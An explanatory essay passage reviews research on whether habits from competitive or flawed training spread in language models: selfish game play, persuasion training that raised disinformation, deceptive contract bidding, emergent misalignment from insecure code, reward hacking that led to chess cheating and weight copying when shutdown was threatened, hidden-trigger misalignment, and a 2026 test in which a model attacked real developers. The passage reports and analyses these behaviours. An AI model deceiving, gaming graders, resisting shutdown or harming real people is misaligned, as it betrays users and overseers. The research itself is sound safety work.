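The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games. In a typical public goods game, four players each have 10 points and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60 per cent, and the players then divide it equally. Each contributed point becomes 1.6 points, so the group gains 0.6, but the contributor gets only 0.4 back. The group therefore earns the most when everyone contributes all their points, but each player earns more by keeping their own.

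Training on games of reciprocity between two players produced no such improvement, possibly because returning a single partner's favours can be good for the model itself, whereas in a larger group it has to take account of several others at once. The complexity of the games also had to suit the model's ability. The 35 per cent reduction was the largest, so other set-ups did less well or didn't work at all.

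This makes it harder to predict how far the selfishness that Jiao and colleagues found would spread. They also trained on a two-player game, but they tested with short choices and a questionnaire, which are much closer to the training game than the environments in *Pedagogical Games* are. A model might become less generous in the Dictator Game without treating a customer or colleague any worse. But selfish habits may spread more easily than cooperative ones, so the failure of one kind of moral training doesn't prove that selfish training would fail too.

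Larger-scale training for good behaviour has also had broad effects. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes research at OpenAI that rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios instead of abstract games. The trained models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside their training, and the improvements persisted when testers tried to undermine them. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can change a language model's general tendencies. It doesn't show that training on a simple game can do the same, because the scenarios were chosen to resemble situations where the traits matter.

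The effect of a competitive game also depends on what it rewards. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studies games such as Avalon, in which some players hide which side they are on. Training made the models better at inferring hidden roles and predicting what others would decide, but how their social behaviour changed depended on the reward.

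### When the selfish model charges less

Lu and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-4o to follow different theories of human behaviour. The "rational" version maximises its own payoff, while the "moral" version weighs that against what would happen if everyone did the same. The researchers calculated the best moves in their economic games under each theory, wrote out the reasoning and trained GPT-4o to imitate it. They then tested both versions on dilemmas about self-driving cars and on a pricing game, so the criticism in *MoralReason* about similar test games applies less to their work than to that of Tennant and colleagues.

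In the dilemmas, both versions approved of cars that save the most lives. The rational version became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be passengers, while the moral version's answers stayed the same. The original GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself.

In the pricing game, two sellers repeatedly set prices. The competitive price in the table is the Nash equilibrium, at which neither seller can gain if only it changes its price.

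| Model | Prices when the prompt hinted at collusion | Prices when the prompt stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above competitive |
| Rational version | Moderately above competitive | Competitive |
| Moral version | Above competitive, but the lowest of the three | Well below competitive |

The original model, which was generous in the prisoner's dilemma, charged customers the most. When two sellers cooperate, they keep prices high at their customers' expense. The rational version was more selfish towards its partner in the training games but charged customers less in this one. A test with two players can't show how a model will treat a third person harmed by the players' cooperation.

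The rational version did take advantage of customers when a prompt hinted at collusion, but less than the original model did. *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, an earlier version of the same paper, also reports that fine-tuning on these preferences improved results on safety benchmarks for bias, unnecessary refusals and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, with little effect on factual accuracy.

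These results show that preferences taught in a few games can influence a model's decisions in quite different tasks. They are weaker evidence about exploiters trained only on their score against one partner, because the training examples here explained the reasoning behind self-interest, so the model could learn a general principle directly. An exploiter would have to form any such principle by itself, and may never need one to score well.

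### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In a market, a model can gain by exploiting its audience instead of its competitor. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions of the text. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the winning version. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

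El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful. They used GPT-4o to check for several kinds of harmful content before and after training. The table gives the percentage of messages containing each kind for text feedback.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
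| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

El and Zou highlight a 188.6 per cent increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49 across 1,024 test articles. Such an increase could matter a great deal for a model that writes millions of posts, but about 95 per cent of the trained model's posts still passed the check for disinformation. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter over the same training, from about 80 posts to 57, even though its posts became more popular with the simulated audience.

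The researchers repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populism rose again, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts again reached 4.79 per cent after text feedback, but the untrained model started at 2.70 per cent this time, so the increase was 77 per cent. The audience only judges the messages, so it can't have affected what the untrained model wrote. The larger increase in the first experiment was therefore partly due to a low starting point.

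The examples suggest carelessness at least as much as a motive to deceive. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78, a change that gains the writer almost nothing. A model that has learned to add vivid details will sometimes invent them, whether or not it tends to take advantage of readers. Buyers may still be misled, and in a test with human participants, the trained Llama model's sales pitches were preferred to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

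El and Zou tested each model on new products, candidates or articles, but only in the domain where it had trained. They didn't check whether a model trained to sell electronics also became more deceptive about politics or less generous in the Dictator Game. Their results show that competition for an audience can increase some kinds of dishonesty within a task, and that this dishonesty can affect people who aren't opponents. The results provide no evidence that it spreads to other tasks.

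### Do deceptive strategies carry over?

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader effect. In its simulation, two agents compete for a contract. Each has a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the agents say. Another copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the private descriptions and counts the false claims. The researchers used 50 scenarios from various industries and six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

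Ying and colleagues let each agent review a session and rewrite its own instructions once. They gave some agents no guidance on how to improve and encouraged others to be honest or to deceive. The table averages the results for the six models when they had neither permission to deceive nor guidance.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
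| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The agents made false claims in most sessions from the beginning, so competition over repeated sessions can't have created the behaviour. Their success rose about sixfold while the number of false claims rose by about a tenth, so much of the improvement probably came from something other than the additional false claims, such as answering the client's request more closely or telling more convincing lies. One revision is also too little evidence for the paper's claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which would require showing that deception persists against alternative strategies over many rounds.

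The claim that deception generalises comes from tests in nine new bidding scenarios. Agents won between 11 and 22 per cent of these before revising their instructions. Afterwards, the Gemini and Qwen agents encouraged to deceive won all nine, while the Qwen agent encouraged to be honest won 67 per cent, or about six. These figures measure wins, so we can't infer from them how much of the agents' success came from deception. The agents with perfect scores had also been guided towards deception, and every scenario was still a competition for a contract.

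The contrast with honest agents is also doubtful because the supposedly honest strategies weren't honest by the study's own measure. After guidance to be honest, Gemini and Kimi made between 5.3 and 5.4 false claims per session, compared with roughly 3.7 for agents without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of distinct deceptive claims.

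The agents' written reflections are better evidence that some of the deception was deliberate. Without any guidance, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 per cent of turns, and Qwen in 60 per cent. An agent that writes down a plan to mislead the client and then follows it hasn't just misjudged its own abilities. But the agents were instructed to win the contest, and the study didn't test whether they would mislead anyone when no contract was at stake.

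The revisions also could not have left a lasting disposition in the models themselves, because Ying and colleagues changed only the written instructions, whereas Jiao and colleagues changed their model's weights. If the same model plays the next session without the revised instructions, it will be exactly as inclined to deceive as it was before the first.

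## Why might an exploitative habit spread in a language model but not in a StarCraft agent?

A language model that learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma also became more selfish in tests outside the game. One widely discussed explanation for such effects starts with what the model learned before its competitive training.

A language model first learns to predict a large amount of text, including the words of doctors, swindlers and fictional villains. To predict what a swindler will write next, it has to capture how swindlers behave in many situations. Later training teaches the model to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can still write as the other characters. According to the character hypothesis, training on one bad act strengthens the kind of character (researchers usually say "persona") that would commit it, including that character's other habits.

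An exploitative habit has much less to spread to in a StarCraft network. AlphaStar's networks learned many styles of play from human games, so an exploiter rewarded for one early attack could plausibly become more aggressive in general. But those styles are all ways of moving units around a map, and the network has learned nothing about customers or promises. The StarCraft half of this comparison is an inference from how the networks work, because the experiments below all used language models.

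A calculation shows why a single act could matter. Suppose a model answers as a careful assistant 99 per cent of the time and as a malicious one 1 per cent of the time. The careful assistant puts a security flaw into a program once in 1,000 requests, and the malicious one does it half the time. If a program has a flaw, the odds that the malicious assistant wrote it are 0.01 × 0.5 to 0.99 × 0.001, or about five to one. But if the user asked for a flawed program to show to a class, both assistants would write one, so the flaw is no evidence of malice.

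Training adjusts the weights to make the flawed programs more likely, without carrying out this calculation. It can make them more likely by strengthening a malicious character or by teaching a narrow habit of writing flawed code.

### Training on one bad act

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to judge the answers. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman when a user said they had had enough of their husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned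 answers rose to about 50 per cent.

Control models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, so the cause wasn't simply more training on code. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't change either if the users in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the change depends on the assistant's apparent intention, as the character hypothesis predicts.

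The trained models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they hadn't just lost their safety training. The effect also appeared in a model that had never been trained as an assistant, which suggests that the characters come from the original training text. Other researchers found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside a network. Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then appeared on unrelated questions.

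*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more direct demonstration, in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers to personal questions that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When later questions asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Liking Wagner is harmless, so the model must have supplied the rest of the character itself.

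### Harmless cheating

Writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user is a fairly serious wrong. Reward hacking, scoring well through a flaw in how a task is graded, can be much milder. It also resembles what an exploiter does, except that the weakness is in the grader instead of an opponent.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on 1,073 short dialogues in which a user set a task and explained how they would grade it. For example, the user might ask for an email and say they would check whether it included polite phrases. The assistant then wrote a poor answer that scored well. The researchers removed any dialogue in which the assistant lied or gave harmful advice.

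The habit spread to a very different task. When the trained GPT-4.1 played chess through a computer's command line, it tried to hack the game 94 per cent of the time. Hacking it meant studying the program that ran the game, finding a weakness and faking a win. The training had made the model more likely to cheat but no better at it. When the researchers told it to hack, it succeeded 8 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent before training.

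GPT-4.1 also gave some broadly misaligned answers. It wrote fantasies about dictatorship and, when told that it would be shut down, sometimes tried to copy its own weights. Misaligned answers were generally less common than after training on insecure code, although attempts to copy the weights were more common. Broad misalignment didn't appear when Taylor and colleagues trained only on the coding tasks, so a wide variety of cheating was necessary. One possible reason is that a model trained only on coding tasks can learn a specific trick with unit tests, whereas examples of cheating at poems, emails and summaries have only the cheating in common, so the model may learn to cheat in general.

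### Permission and hidden triggers

In 2025, Anthropic studied reward hacking in coding tasks from its own production training. A model that learned to cheat on these tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. Anthropic then added a line to the training prompts saying that cheating was acceptable, a method researchers call inoculation prompting. The model cheated as much as before, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

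Anthropic compared the effect to the party game Mafia, in which a friend's lies aren't evidence of dishonesty because lying is part of the game. On this view, a model could learn ruthless tactics in a clearly marked game without becoming ruthless elsewhere, much as Nguyen's striving players drop their goal when the game ends.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether permission removes the broader misalignment or only hides it. They repeated the experiment that trained models on conversations in which users asked for insecure code for teaching, then asked the usual questions. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 per cent when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class and said that the request was for legitimate purposes only. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent, so the original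 control is reliable for GPT-4o but much less so for GPT-4.1.

The same thing happened with other remedies. The researchers mixed bad examples with good ones, or followed the bad examples with further training on good conversations:

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% on a question about being bored on a fishing trip |
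| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% when told to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% when told to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentions a class |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It is hard to classify as a narrow or a broad habit, because a narrow trigger sets off a wide range of behaviour. When someone mentions the sea, the model trained on fish recipes gives harmful answers about money or boredom as well as recommending bad fish.

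They suggest that training both shifts a model's behaviour in general and teaches it behaviour tied to features of the training examples. This also helps to explain why GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20 per cent of the time after training on 6,000 insecure programs, although the calculation about two characters would make the malicious one almost certain after a handful. With prompts that evoked coding, the rate was 65 per cent.

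The triggers can be hard to guess. In the Hitler experiment, the researchers tried to prevent the effect by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This mostly worked when they later left the instruction out. But when they put it back, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time, and some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

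A model trained to exploit opponents might therefore treat a customer fairly in ordinary conversation but take advantage of the same customer when the prompt mentions points, rounds or a rival. A test that removes every sign of competition would miss this. Researchers need to add those signs back one at a time, keeping the customer and the payoffs the same.

### When the model finds the cheats itself

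In most of these experiments, the model imitated examples that someone else had written, whereas an exploiter discovers its own tactics through reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov studied a situation closer to the exploiter's in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on varied coding tasks with flawed grading. Unlike Anthropic, they didn't first train the models on documents describing the cheats.

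Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. In one set of tasks, the researchers varied the tests so that no single cheat would work on all of them, but the models found one that did, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

The cheating partly carried over to new settings. The trained models tried to cheat much more often than the original models in a chess environment, on *School of Reward Hacks* and on a task in which they could obtain more processors than they were allowed. But they often tried their first idea and then stopped. In a maze task, the model could have searched the computer for the file that set its reward. It rarely looked, but it exploited the file successfully when it did.

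Yudelson and Ivanov found that training barely changed the models' character. The models gave ordinary answers to Betley and colleagues' questions and showed almost no sabotage or similar behaviour on six tests that Anthropic had used to detect it. The exception was one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of cheats and a slight drive to use them, but not a general disposition.

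They also tried telling the model, partway through training, that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable, while still rewarding it for cheating. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but the model still didn't become broadly misaligned. This is hard to explain with the character hypothesis, because a character that cheats after a clear prohibition should be worse than one that cheats with permission, and its other bad habits should have appeared too.

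Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples, so a lack of susceptibility probably doesn't explain the result. The training may have been too weak or too focused on software. The lack of documents about reward hacking may also matter, since reading them could teach a model to treat all cheats as one trait and to associate that trait with malice. A group at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used such documents with open models and found some misalignment, but not consistently.

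It may also matter who wrote the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so. When they then asked it general questions under the same instruction, 21.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the wrong trivia answers, compared with 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. A model's own answers already fit the character it is playing, so learning from them may require less change. In reinforcement learning, all of the answers are the model's own.

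For an agent trained to beat opponents, Yudelson and Ivanov's study is therefore a better guide than the experiments with insecure code. It suggests that the agent is more likely to acquire a wider set of tricks than a new character. However, reinforcement learning can produce broad changes, as it did in the model that became more selfish after training on the prisoner's dilemma.

### Good habits spread too

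The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model broadly comes from training for good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas of life. They trained one model with these conversations in place of 5 per cent of its usual reinforcement learning data, and another with the same amount of data but none of the conversations. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, with 30 of the improvements statistically significant, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points higher.

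A second model, whose special training consisted only of conversations about health, improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent.

As a further control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the 15 traits. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The conversations were not enough without the reward for those traits, just as training on insecure code had little effect on GPT-4o when the user had asked for such code.

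Good behaviour spread widely while cheating hardly spread at all, perhaps because the two studies rewarded different things. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded honesty and caution directly, in realistic conversations with people. Yudelson and Ivanov's graders rewarded a model for passing a test, which it could do by many different tricks. Good behaviour also suits the helpful character that the model already plays, so training may only have to strengthen it. Neither study tests these explanations, and the two studies used different models.

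If the first explanation is right, an exploitative habit should spread most when training rewards taking advantage of people directly, in varied and realistic conversations. The habit would be more likely to spread in a model rewarded for overcharging confused customers than in one rewarded for winning at poker, even if both learned to exploit mistakes.

Good training may also limit how far the effects of bad training spread. The researchers later took a model with the beneficial traits and trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on general misalignment questions fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model that hadn't had any of this reinforcement learning. The protection could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

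### One character or several?

If a single malicious character caused emergent misalignment, we might expect its bad habits to appear together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight bad habits separately, including deception, discrimination, abusive content and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them with about 3,200 questions, leaving out any that overlapped with a dataset's subject.

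Their measure of change allows for how often the model misbehaved before training. If r is the original rate and r′ the new one, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that deceives in 60 per cent of cases before training and 76 per cent afterwards has a shift of 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4. The table gives average shifts across the datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
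|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B changed by similar amounts overall, but only Qwen3-8B became noticeably more sycophantic. Domingues and colleagues also gave the trained models the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Scores on these questions predicted how much a model had changed overall, but were poor at predicting which behaviours had changed. When two trained models had identical scores, the largest difference between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance would produce.

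These results are evidence against a single villainous character behind all the bad behaviour. They are consistent with several characters, strengthened by different datasets, but also with a collection of partly separate habits and no underlying character. The OpenAI study also provides evidence against a single character. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated, by 0.107 on average, although a single common factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, more than chance would explain.

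Part of Ministral-3-14B's large shift may be plain error, because the model also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but it may be less resistant than it looks, because the training method adjusted only some parts of its unusual network.

The eight behaviours don't include taking advantage of another person's mistake. Deception is probably the closest, and it rose in every model. But a model could deceive more without exploiting anyone, or exploit a customer's error without saying anything false. So even a detailed profile like this can't replace a direct test for an exploitative disposition.

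### Attacking and defending in turn

Some language models train as exploiters part of the time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety game in which one model plays both sides. As attacker, it tries to get the defender to give a harmful answer or to trick it into refusing a harmless request. As defender, it tries to answer well. A separate model judges the result, and each side loses whatever the other gains from the defender's answer. In AlphaStar, exploiters and main agents had separate networks, but here both roles train the same weights.

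In theory, the game should produce a safe defender. Suppose a refusal always scores zero and a harmful answer scores less than zero. If any request led to a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better to refuse. So at equilibrium, no request leads to an answer the judge considers harmful. Real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, but it moved in this direction. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

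| Training | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Defender only | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% |
| Both roles | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% |

*The last two models also practised ordinary conversation.*

The model that had practised both attacking and defending was harder to attack than the model in the second row, which had only defended. Liu and colleagues explain that the defence-only model overfitted to a fixed set of attacks, whereas the other model faced new attacks as its defence improved. AlphaStar's designers wanted the same benefit from exploiters.

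This may not contradict the idea that practising bad acts creates a bad character. The attacker's instructions specified the model's role, much like the permission in Anthropic's experiment, and the same weights were also rewarded for safe answers. The safety tests also can't rule out a change of character, because they mainly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues' misaligned models usually refused those too.

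Researchers could test how training in the attacking role affects the two-role model's behavior outside that role by asking it general questions, first without instructions and then with prompts that resemble the attacker's. The researchers who trained this model also trained one only as an attacker, which would be a useful comparison. If the attacker-only model became broadly misaligned and the two-role model didn't, the defender's rewards probably prevented the broader misalignment.

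### Was it only a game?

A habit stays within a game only if the model behaves differently when real people are involved. An incident in July 2026 suggests that this isn't guaranteed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard security exercise in which the player must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

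In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

In its written reasoning, the model treated its targets as part of the exercise. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) quotes a passage in which the model judged that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still concluded that the developers there were part of the scenario. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often reached this conclusion for invalid reasons.

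Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This suggests that it didn't attack only because it thought nobody was real. The researchers got similar results with models from other companies.

Even if the "only a game" explanation is right, people outside the game can't rely on the model to leave them alone. The explanation is still possible because the replays were simulations, and the model may have answered the direct question correctly without applying the answer while it worked on the task. But that would mean the model can say that people are real and still treat them as part of the exercise.

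Four earlier incidents point to a similar problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. That gave them a much better excuse. Still, Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and were willing to cause harm to complete a task.

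This looks more like recklessness than a wish to take advantage of people. A model whose only goal is the flag will use a stranger's trust if that helps and otherwise ignore the stranger. The incidents also don't show that training against opponents caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
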